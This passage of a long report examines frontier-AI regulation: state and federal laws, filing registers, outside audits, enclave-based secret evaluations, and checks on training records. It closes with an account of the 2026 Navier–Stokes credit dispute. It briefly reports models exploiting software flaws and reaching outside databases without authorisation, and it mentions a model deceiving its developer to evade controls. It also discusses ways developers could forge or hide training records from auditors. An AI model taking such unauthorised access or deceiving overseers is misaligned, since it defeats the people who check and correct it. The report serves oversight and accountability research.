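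Singer and colleagues call the law "a critical first step" and note that it has already inspired laws in New York and Illinois. They also find that California needs to get better at evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Important choices remain, such as how detailed a company's safety framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The study discloses that some contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in these choices. One author now works at the California office that receives the reports, another works at Anthropic, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI.

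SB 53's definitions explain the worry about incidents. Singer and colleagues write that in the year since the law passed, models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. But a "critical safety incident" generally requires death, injury or the harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that greatly raises the risk of catastrophe. A developer therefore might not have to report that its model broke into another company's database.

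The same is true of the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI each found in internet cryptography. The discoveries hurt nobody, so they were probably not incidents under SB 53. If either company had assessed its discovery as a catastrophic risk from internal use, it would have sent the state a summary within about three months, and the public would not have seen it.

Outsiders cannot yet judge from official figures how much companies report, because California's duty to publish anonymised summaries of incidents begins on 1 January 2027. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), written before the law took effect, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The statute supports much of this criticism. It requires the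 Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports and protects employees who speak up, but it gives the office no power to inspect a company's records. Illinois, by contrast, will require yearly outside audits from 2028.

### Three bills in Congress

Federal law may go further than the state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress in early December: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. That would produce official records from before a model's release, which the state laws mostly do not.

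The bills differ in how early those records would begin. Under MONITOR, a developer would need approval to release a model, so the regulator would have an application and a decision for each one. SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies' own staff use them, so the first official test could come soon after training and would also cover models that the public never sees. FRONTIER, the least prescriptive of the three, sets no binding federal safety standards.

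SAFE would also let CAISI, a federal body, require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their models' abilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. Calculating a rate of growth requires at least two dated measurements, so to use this power CAISI would probably need dated records of successive models and the computation behind them, much like the loss figures that OpenAI published voluntarily in November.

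None of the three bills is close to becoming law. Only SAFE has sponsors from both parties, and it has just one Republican sponsor. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. At the current pace of AI development, companies could train several generations of models in that time.

### Filings without readers

arXiv gives papers both public access and an independent date, but the state laws separate the two. The public can read a developer's release report on the company's own website, but no outside body has to date it or keep earlier versions. Incident reports and internal risk summaries go to an outside office that knows when it received them, but the law exempts them from public-records requests. A company that redacts a published report must keep the full text for five years. It does not have to deposit a copy or a hash, so a sceptic could not be sure that the text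 it later produced was the original.

A preprint's date counts because other physicists see the paper and remember it. Only a few officials may read a confidential register, so rivals and critics would not know if a developer failed to file. Anyone can check the public list of US clinical trials for missing results, but only the regulator could count the gaps in a secret list, and it might not want to publicize them.

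For some purposes, a few official readers are enough. Suppose someone sues Larkfield in September and argues that it knew about a danger before it released its model. The court needs one reliable document showing what the company told the state in June, whether or not anyone else read it at the time. The law can also punish a company for lying and require it to file, while a preprint archive can't fine an author or demand a paper. Legal registers therefore work well for deciding responsibility but poorly for deciding credit, which depends on what the rest of the field has seen.

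States could recover part of the public function while keeping the filings confidential. For each filing, the office could publish the company's name, the date of receipt and a hash of the document, perhaps in the scheduled batches that Reilly suggests. The public could then count the filings and check any document that later became public against its hash. New York might not need a new law for this, because the RAISE Act lets the state add reporting and publication requirements by regulation. The Act mentions requiring developers to send their safety frameworks to the office, which would give at least those documents a date recorded outside the company.

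New York's AI office is part of the state's financial regulator. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests using an existing platform for financial regulation to pass confidential reports securely to other states. More officials would see each report, and one state's failure to act on it would matter less, but the public still could not read it.

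### Burden and leaks

Belfield rejects the possible objection that registers waste developers' time, arguing that a company about to start a frontier training run has already planned when and where it will happen, so writing this down takes a tiny fraction of the run's resources. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, the Daily Herald reported, and the state's House passed it unanimously. But support from two of the richest developers is weak evidence that the burden would be light for a small one. McKernon and colleagues warn that start-ups may eventually cross the thresholds too, which is one reason they want short entries and model families.

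The risk of leaks is more serious. A full register would show thieves where companies keep their most valuable models and how they guard them, and it could show spies which country was ahead. Belfield argues that the largest computing sites are becoming too big to hide, since anyone with satellite images can see their power supplies. That may be true of a building's location, but security plans can still be kept secret. The state laws address this risk by restricting access and permitting redactions.

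Officials could avoid much of the danger by collecting less. A regulator needs only a salted hash to prove later what a security plan contained on a certain day, and the hash would be useless to a thief. Officials still have to read the plan to judge whether it is any good, but they can read it at the company's offices and leave it there.

### Models below the threshold

These laws all use computation to decide which models to cover, but it is an imperfect guide. Better methods let developers build more capable models with the same number of operations, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable each year. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest several alternative tests. They would register a model if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, was trained on at least 10¹⁴ tokens (fragments of text), or uses at least 10¹² parameters at a time when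 it runs. They would lower the computation threshold to 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on data from dangerous fields such as biology or cyberattack, or shown to make dangerous work in those fields easier.

Distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one, is another way to stay below a compute threshold. Suppose Larkfield distils its model, which took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, into a small one using a further 5 × 10²⁴. The state laws count the original training run and any later changes a developer makes to an existing model. A lawyer could argue that the small model is new and that its total is therefore only one-twentieth of the state threshold. Under the European Commission's guidelines, developers must include the original model's computation, according to Technology's Legal Edge in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for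 general purpose AI models* (2025). If the Commission counts the same way for systemic risk, the total is about 3.05 × 10²⁶, far above the EU's threshold. The guidelines are not legally binding, though, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

The revenue test has a similar weakness. A new company with billions from investors and nothing to sell yet could train a frontier model without counting as "large", so it would not have to publish its risk assessments.

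Lawmakers expected some of these problems. The Commission can designate a model that a developer failed to report, if it learns that the model exists. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and must consider whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered. Outside verification is important for any register because the main evidence that a run stayed below 10²⁶ operations is now usually the developer's own count.

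### Different rules in different states

Companies with customers nationwide have to follow every state's rules. Levi, a lawyer at the firm Skadden, and colleagues describe "an emerging patchwork" in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The White House shares the concern. According to the consultancy ML Strategies, it issued an order in December 2025 that favoured a single, light federal system and called on the Justice Department to challenge conflicting state laws.

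Other lawyers who have compared the texts see less conflict. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that all three states use the same core template, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that together they are effectively a national framework. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, also describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

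The remaining differences affect dates. If a developer discovers a critical incident at noon on Monday 4 January 2027, its reports to New York and Illinois are due by noon on Thursday 7 January, while California allows until 19 January. In New York and Illinois, the reporting period can also begin when the company knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened, which may be days before it is certain. A company can meet all three deadlines by following the strictest one and sending the same report to each state.

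All three laws also let the state accept an equivalent federal incident report in place of a state one. Illinois will do so only if the federal rules require independent audits, and New York still requires a copy. Until such federal rules exist, three separate offices will each hold a dated account of the same incident. This duplication helps establish what a company knew and when, because a company that changed its story between filings would leave evidence of the change.

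## The case for outside checking of training records and evaluation results

Larkfield, the imaginary company from earlier sections, supplied all the figures on its page. An archive could prove that Larkfield reported a score of 61 per cent on 10 July, and a state could fine the company for lying, but someone would still have to find out whether the model really scored 61.

Supporters of outside checking think a dated claim is worth little until someone independent has tested it, so they would put money and effort into checking before archiving. Ordinary readers can't do this because they lack the model's weights and the computers to run them. Outside checkers would need access to the company's confidential material.

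### Four levels of audit

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues set out a detailed plan for outside auditors to verify a developer's safety and security claims, using deep but secure access to its confidential information. The auditors would examine the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions and any models that only its own staff use. Each audit would carry one of four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how far readers can rely on it.

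| Level | Duration | What auditors see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through remote access, with safeguards on or off; some internal documents; the company's statements about training | Undisclosed training runs; deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | Samples of training and test logs; records of how the company used its computers; staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
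| 3, high | Several years | All weights and training data; detailed logs with cryptographic evidence of their origin; internal messages about safety | Compromised monitoring tools or hardware; collusion between several parties |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all the company's computers; inspections at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen |

At level 1, auditors could give Larkfield's model their own biology test and see whether it scored near 61 per cent, but they would take the company's word that training began on 2 March. At level 2, they would repeat some of Larkfield's own tests and read samples of its logs, which might reveal that the company had run a test ten times and published the lowest score. They might also discover a false training date if it affected the logs they sampled. Level 3 is the first level at which auditors could expect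 to find a large hidden training run.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Auditors have already piloted level 1. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible in January, and the plan gives early and late 2027 as possible dates if companies and funders invest heavily. Many of the plan's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models and would gain from more demand for audits, though they are also the people with auditing experience.

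An audit's conclusion can become outdated within days if the company changes the model. The plan therefore ties each conclusion to stated conditions, such as the model version and its safeguards, and withdraws or downgrades the conclusion when those conditions change.

### Choosing and paying the auditors

The plan borrows most of its independence rules from financial auditing. Lead auditors could not own shares in a company they audit. Audit firms could not depend heavily on one client and would have to keep audits separate from consulting. Staff would have to wait a set period before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor, and a separate body would inspect the auditors. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would count that against it.

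Payment is harder to arrange. Even when the fee doesn't depend on the result, an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues cite the "rubber stamping" in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. At level 3 they would require the money to come from someone other than the audited company. It could come from insurers, who lose money when they underestimate a risk, from a common fund run by a regulator, or from an industry levy. There is little evidence on how well these alternatives work, so the plan leaves the choice open but calls for progress by the end of 2026.

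On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that each company promised internal controls, an "independent external auditor" to assess them, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the administration announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

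On 3 December the administration's AI task force added deadlines, according to a White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 December 2026 each company is to set up an internal safety team and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls in place. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

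A company could therefore meet the first deadline by signing a contract for a short level 1 review, and the auditor might start work a month before the standards exist. Under the statement, companies hire their own auditors, the arrangement that worries Brundage and colleagues. Good auditors may also be scarce, since by their estimate only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI.

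Two of the three bills in Congress, MONITOR and FRONTIER, would give outside checkers a legal role. Hashim and colleagues note that both rely on independent verification organisations.

### Running a secret test on a secret model

A company that can read an auditor's secret questions on its own servers might train on them, even by accident, and the next model's score would mean little. The auditor could avoid this by running the model elsewhere, but companies rarely let anyone take a copy of their weights.

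Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a way round the problem that uses a secure enclave, a protected computing environment whose chips encrypt everything in memory, so that even the owner of the machine cannot read it. A double-blind evaluation works in five steps:

1. The company provides a mock version of the model, and the evaluator uses it to write the test software.
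2. One side rents a machine and starts the enclave. The chip signs a hash of the software it is running, with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built in.
3. Each side checks the signature and confirms that the hash matches the software it agreed to.
4. The company sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted. Each side approves the other's code. Either side may black out parts of its own code if a program confirms that those parts use only functions that cannot send data out.
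5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

In a pilot published in November 2026, the team ran Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave with a single Nvidia H100 chip. They gave it questions that no model had ever processed, taken from AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the industry group MLCommons. The questions were meant to draw out harmful answers on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI, a nonprofit auditing institute, judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute supplied a second secret set of questions about harmful content in its own country.

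The two sides did not have to trust each other equally. An enclave protects its users only if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not collude. In this pilot, Google owned the model and ran both the cloud and the services that signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. Some of the model's software was proprietary and would have taken too long to replace, so outsiders could not inspect all of it. AVERI knowingly accepted this and still had to trust Google not to read the questions, though Google would have had to get past many more obstacles than on an ordinary server. Google had to trust the chips and the shared software to protect its weights, but the weights never left its own cloud.

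A more convincing trial would use a larger model on a cloud that neither side owns. The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a lightweight model from an older generation than the Gemini 3.1 Pro that Google launched in February, and the biggest models need many chips working together. Still, the pilot was a large advance on a 2024 trial in which OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's safety institute put five questions to the much older GPT-2. Encryption now adds less than 5 per cent to the computation, and most of the delay comes from legal agreements and code review.

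With a fully independent enclave, Larkfield could no longer read a secret test as it arrived and prepare its model for it. But it could still submit a safer model than the one it planned to release. To prevent this, the enclave could publish the score with a hash of the weights it loaded, and auditors could later compare that hash with the released model's.

### Rerunning parts of a training run

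Auditors can repeat an evaluation in days, but repeating a whole training run would take as much computing power as the original. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, calls a full rerun unworkable. Repeating a short segment takes much less computing power. If auditors start from a saved checkpoint and use the same data, order and settings, their result should be very close to the next saved checkpoint.

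*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes an early scheme of this kind, in which the developer fixes its record with hashes and the checker later chooses which batches of data to examine. In 2021 Jia and colleagues developed the approach most later researchers build on, called proof-of-learning. They wanted a developer to be able to prove that it owned a model, by producing a training history that only the original trainer would have. For an audit, the procedure would be:

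1. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, along with the order of the data and the settings.
2. It deposits hashes of these files.
3. The auditors choose some segments at random, each running from one checkpoint to the next.
4. The developer gives them the starting checkpoint and the data for each chosen segment.
5. The auditors rerun the segment and compare the result with the checkpoint the developer saved.

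*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced proof-of-training-data, a way to show what data produced a given set of weights. One of its methods relies on models briefly memorizing examples they have just been trained on. If Larkfield claims that it trained a model on a certain document just before a checkpoint, that checkpoint should predict the document unusually well.

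Suppose Larkfield's record has 100 segments and 10 of them are false. If the auditors rerun 5, the chance that they miss every false one is

(90/100) × (89/99) × (88/98) × (87/97) × (86/96) ≈ 0.58

so they find at least one with a chance of about 42 per cent. If they rerun 20, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. Both figures assume that a rerun always exposes a false segment. The table also shows what happens if it does so only half the time, and if Larkfield falsified just one segment.

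| Segments rerun | 10 false, always exposed | 10 false, exposed half the time | 1 false, always exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42% | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 90% | 66% | 20% |

Rerunning 20 of 100 segments would take a fifth of the original computation. For Larkfield's model that is 6 × 10²⁵ operations, six times the level at which a developer must notify the European Commission. Checking shorter segments would take much less computation. If Larkfield divided the same run into 10,000 segments and 1,000 were false, rerunning 20 would catch at least one false segment about 88 per cent of the time and take only 0.2 per cent of the original computation. Random checks are much less likely to catch brief tampering. If Larkfield had altered just one of the 10,000 segments, for example to plant a hidden weakness, the auditors would have one chance in 500 of picking it.

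### When an honest rerun doesn't match

Auditors who rerun a segment of training may not get exactly the same result, even if the developer reported it honestly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. If a machine keeps three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that different chips, or the same chip scheduling its operations differently, can produce different results from the same calculation. Developers can switch off the features that cause this, or round the intermediate results so that small differences don't build up. Otherwise auditors have to allow for some mismatch.

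*OVIG* (2026), a paper on checking training, reports that a forger can exploit that allowance, and that longer segments make this easier. Other researchers found ways to build a false record that passed proof-of-learning and took less computation than honest training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) could not report any way of choosing segments that had a formal guarantee of security. Choi and colleagues say their methods caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time. Liu and Sharma object that checking whether a model remembers the declared data is a poor way to detect data the developer never declared.

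Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, measured how well random reruns catch forged training records on three kinds of small neural network. Their forger trained honestly for part of the run, then stopped and invented the rest of the record. The checker reran 10 segments. When the forger skipped half the steps, every forgery failed. When it skipped 30 per cent, 2 to 4 per cent of forgeries passed, and at 10 per cent, 31 to 47 per cent passed. In nearly every case the team traced for one type of network, the forgery passed because the checker had not drawn a false segment.

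The exception shows how a generous allowance for error can help a forger. Nguyen and colleagues divided the mismatch at the end of a segment by the distance the weights moved in the rerun, so a segment with no training scored 1. A segment with 35 real steps out of 50 scored 0.58 and passed, because the checker had set the limit at 0.65 to allow for unreliable hardware.

These networks had at most 500,000 parameters, and the forger did not adapt its methods to beat the check. The full system also took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing time as retraining the network, mainly because the checker trained a reference model first. In the tests, nearly all the accuracy came from the reruns, which took less than 1.5 seconds per submission. A version for large models might be able to skip most of the reference model's training, although the team also used that model to set the limit.

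Liu and Sharma worked at a larger scale. Their software takes a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update and replays randomly chosen updates. Someone trying to cheat has to change either many weights, which a replay is likely to expose, or the fingerprint. For a model with two billion parameters, the system slowed training by at most 19 per cent and increased memory use by at most 11 per cent. It relies on a disguised program that the developer runs on its own computers but supposedly cannot copy or alter. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption, and a determined company might find a way round it.

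Protected hardware could take over the checking of training records. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a design in which a secure processor recalculates some training steps at times the developer cannot predict. The processor is much slower than the chips doing the training, so the checks have to be rare.

Cryptographers are also working on zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) lists several recent systems that apply these proofs to training. Such systems could remove the need to show auditors any weights. But Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, which is far too slow for a frontier run.

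### Cost, secrecy and unrecorded runs

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. A $5 million audit would take about 1 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $500 million a year, the threshold for a large company under the state laws. A start-up might find even level 1 too expensive, and Brundage and colleagues accept that some small companies could abandon products as a result.

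Companies also fear that auditors will leak their secrets. Under the plan, auditors could work at the company's offices or on devices it monitors, and only a few members of the team would see the most sensitive material. The board would get the full report and the public a summary. Businesses considering a merger already share secrets under similar rules. But some auditors may also work for rival AI companies, and a contract can't make them forget what they have learned.

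Unrecorded runs are the hardest problem, because auditors cannot rerun a segment of a run they don't know about. Larkfield could hand over a perfect record of run 4-A and never mention another model it had trained for its own staff.

The best available reply is to account for how the computers were used throughout the year. Run 4-A took 89 days, so the same machines could have completed three more runs of that size in the rest of the year. Auditors would ask how the machines were used on the remaining days and check the answer against usage logs. Much of the time would probably have gone to serving customers and running small experiments. This accounting is technically difficult, and auditors at the lower levels would mostly have to trust the company's figures. It would also miss any computers that Larkfield had secretly rented elsewhere, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues propose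 rewards for whistleblowers who report them.

### Sealing the record before the audit

A rerun can show that one checkpoint leads to the next, but not when the developer made either of them, so a run from June would pass the same test as a run from March. A company that expects an audit in September could also replace an awkward test log in August, or prepare a clean record from a different run.

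Timestamps can prevent this kind of rewriting. If Larkfield had deposited a hash at the end of each of its 100 training segments, it would have made a deposit about every 21 hours. In September it would have to produce files that matched those hashes, so the auditors would notice if it had altered one. The auditors should also check that each segment starts where the previous one ended and that the last one ends at the model they are auditing. Otherwise the company could present an accurate record of a different model. It could also deposit hashes of its full evaluation logs on the day it ran the evaluations.

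The deposits must come before the auditors choose their segments. If Larkfield knew which 20 they would rerun, it could run those honestly and invent the other 80. Nguyen and colleagues suggest choosing segments with a random number that doesn't exist until after the deposit, such as the hash of the next block in a public chain. The choices should also stay hidden until the developer has committed the whole run, because a developer who knows them all can safely fake the other segments.

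Larkfield could establish the earliest possible date of each checkpoint, as well as the latest, by using that morning's latest Bitcoin block to set the order of the data in each segment. Nobody could have known the order before the block appeared, so if an accurate rerun reproduced the checkpoint, Larkfield must have trained that segment after that point and before it deposited the hash. The auditors could then date each part of the run to within about a day.

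## What a date can settle: the Navier–Stokes dispute of September 2026

In September 2026, two groups announced, within about twelve hours of each other, closely related results about fluid motion. Each could give the exact date it found its proof, but they still disputed the credit. One group had spent months entering its unpublished drafts into the other's software, so the argument soon moved from who was first to where the second result had come from.

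### From August to the announcements

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in finite time. The Euler equations describe the same motion without viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid. A blow-up is easier to produce if an outside force pushes the fluid, and the official prize problem allows such a force as long as it is smooth.

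Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on such blow-ups for almost a year. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) dates their breakthrough to 15 August. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, by 22 August they had a proof for the Euler equations and had checked it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. They kept the proof private while they worked on a readable version.

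OpenAI gives its account in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). It had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On Tuesday 1 September, its staff heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and they decided to try the model on all the open ones. One group, with about 10,000 agents working at once, reached a proof of blow-up for Navier–Stokes on Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model took 17 more hours to formalise it in Lean.

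Meanwhile Buckmaster had heard that a rumour about his work was circulating, and on 3 September he wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI. They spoke on Sunday the 6th, and the talks went badly. Buckmaster released the pair's results just before midnight on Monday the 7th, and OpenAI announced its own late the next morning. If both had submitted to arXiv at those times, their timestamps would have been half a day apart and the papers would have appeared in the same Tuesday evening list.

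### Two accounts of the private talks

Buckmaster says OpenAI made him two offers. Under the first, the pair would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post the Navier–Stokes result a day later. Under the second, Buckmaster alone would write the Navier–Stokes paper and acknowledge that an OpenAI model had solved the problem. He says that Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher on the calls, "twice asserted that he wanted Levent removed from authorship" and complained that Alpöge worked for Anthropic. When Buckmaster said he would go public, Bubeck asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" Buckmaster took this as a threat and declined both offers.

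Bubeck replied on X on 8 September, as The Next Web reports in *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. He says he "never ever" asked to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work. By his account, they were discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's proof with Buckmaster as lead author, and he said it would be simpler if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic. He thought it inappropriate for a rival's employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. He also says he could not treat Alpöge as an independent academic because the pair had admitted using internal Anthropic models. He says the call turned hostile and that Buckmaster threatened to take unfounded accusations to the press. He apologised "deeply" for the remark about Buckmaster's career and says he took it back immediately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly supported him within half an hour.

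The Next Web could not verify either account and notes that no independent process has tested them. Outsiders did not hear the calls that would settle what Bubeck asked for, how he said it and whether he retracted the remark at once. But both men agree on the gist of the career remark, and Bubeck confirms that a screenshot of his first text to Alpöge is genuine. In it he wrote that the model had found the proof "with very little human input" and that the academic credit should go to the pair.

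The two accounts of the authorship quarrel may conflict less than they seem to. In both, Buckmaster is offered the chance to write up OpenAI's proof, and Alpöge's employer is the obstacle. Buckmaster's sentence doesn't specify which paper Bubeck meant. If Bubeck meant the Navier–Stokes paper, his denial and Buckmaster's complaint could both be accurate. Archives and registers wouldn't help resolve this because they don't record telephone calls.

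The claim about human input is easier to examine, because OpenAI later published an account of the work. Buckmaster says he learned during the calls that a whole team had worked on the problem and had first tried the model on easier ones, which undermined the claim. OpenAI's post describes similar human involvement. Its staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, and used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. Bubeck maintains that nobody on the team had research-level knowledge of fluid dynamics, so they could not have contributed to the mathematics. That is compatible with the post, since people can steer thousands of agents without supplying a mathematical idea.

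### Four questions and four kinds of record

Apart from the calls, the dispute involves four separate questions that much of the argument treated as one. The table shows which records would have been enough to answer them. A run log here means a dated record of what people told the agents to do and what the agents read and wrote.

| Question | Public preprint | Sealed record | Dated run log | Dated list of training data |
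|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had which theorem first? | Yes, by date of publication | Yes, by date of possession | For OpenAI's results only | No |
| When did OpenAI send its first prompt? | No | Only if it contained the log | Yes, if the log is complete | No |
| Had the pair's drafts helped train the model? | No | No | No | Largely |
| Did the rumour shape OpenAI's approach? | No | No | Partly | No |

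### Who had which theorem

The groups did not prove the same theorem, which makes priority simpler than the headlines suggested.

| Blow-up result | Who | When they say they had it | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler, with a smooth outside force | Buckmaster and Alpöge | 15 August; checked in Lean by 22 August | 7 September |
| Euler, with no force | OpenAI | Between 1 and 5 September | 8 September |
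| Navier–Stokes, with a smooth outside force | OpenAI | 5 September; checked in Lean by 6 September | 8 September |
| An easier version of Navier–Stokes | Buckmaster and Alpöge | Not fully checked by 7 September | Mentioned on 7 September, proof held back |

OpenAI recognises the pair's priority on the first result, and nobody else has claimed the third. Public dates were enough to establish this much, even though the two sides were barely speaking to each other.

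Only the pair's own word supports the August dates so far. The pair could have proved those dates by timestamping a hash of their Lean file on 22 August, which would have taken a few minutes and revealed nothing. This method works better for mathematical proofs than for test scores. A company can timestamp hashes of eight invented scores and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right. That wouldn't work with proofs, because anyone can run Lean on the file once its owner reveals it, and Lean would reject an invented proof.

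Sealed files might have made the talks easier. Bubeck says he learned only during the call that the pair had solved Euler and not Navier–Stokes. If the two sides had exchanged hashes of their proofs beforehand, both could have spoken more freely, because each could later show what it had before the call. But the pair's hash would not have stopped OpenAI from working on Navier–Stokes, and the pair would still have felt pressure to publish before their papers were ready.

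A date also can't settle how to divide credit for an idea. According to Quanta Magazine, both groups relied heavily on the work of two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. By 2023 they had made a version of the Euler equations blow up by layering an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows. The outside force they used was too rough to meet the prize conditions, so the remaining step was to make it smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls them the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. Hardly anyone disputes their share of the credit, partly because their work was already public when the race began.

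OpenAI's paper gives readers less information about who did what. *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, hosted on the company's own server, lists OpenAI as its only author, whereas particle physicists list every member of a collaboration, even when there are a thousand. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the solution a milestone, partly because the paper has a company as its author but acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced it together.

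### When the agents started

Buckmaster says he asked when OpenAI had sent its first prompt and got no direct answer for some time. He says the people on the call eventually agreed that it had been in the past few days, after word of the pair's work had reached the company. OpenAI's post gives the date as 1 September and says the effort followed the rumours. The two sides now roughly agree on the date, and OpenAI's figures are consistent with each other. If the agents finished on Saturday 5 September after 88 hours, they started between 8 a.m. on Tuesday the 1st and 8 a.m. on Wednesday the 2nd.

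Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) still confused the dates. It reported that OpenAI deployed the agents on 28 August, the day OpenAI says it began training the model. Agents that started then and ran for 88 hours would have finished by the afternoon of 1 September. The four days matter because a start on 28 August would have come before the rumours that OpenAI says prompted the work.

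A dated log would remove the confusion, and OpenAI must have most of the material for one. But unless an outside service had timestamped the entries each day, readers would have to trust that nobody had edited them since. Even a timestamped log could leave out an earlier attempt.

The log would also be enormous. The agents used about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes alone. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need more than seven centuries to read them without a break. The instructions people wrote are a tiny part of the log but matter most to the dispute. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts. If it published them with timestamps, everyone else could read them too.

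### The drafts in Codex

Buckmaster and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions. OpenAI's people told him that the model did not look up user data, but when he asked again about training, he got no answer. Even if the model did not look up the drafts, it could have absorbed a useful idea by training on them, without anyone opening the files. Buckmaster says he does not know whether this happened and is not accusing anyone.

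In its post, OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release, but says that, "while unlikely", it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. To de-identify data, the company removes details that could identify the customer.

On Wednesday 9 September the company went much further, telling the New York Times that nothing Buckmaster had typed into Codex "over the last two months" could have affected the system, even through training. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes the statement. The two months began around 9 July, so the denial covers the breakthrough of 15 August but not the earlier months of the project. It also mentions only Buckmaster's prompts, although both men worked on the drafts.

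The two statements are consistent if OpenAI stopped adding customers' data to this model's training set around the beginning of July. Only the early drafts could then have reached the model, and Buckmaster says progress was slow in that period. The July date is a guess, and OpenAI could publish the actual one.

The pair could answer part of the question by saying which kind of account they used and what its data settings were. Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, and that people with personal accounts can opt out. If the pair had business accounts or had opted out, OpenAI would have had to break its own rules to train on their work. The Next Web lists the facts that would settle the matter: which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on that data,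 and whether the company releases its agents' logs. No such logs appear to be public.

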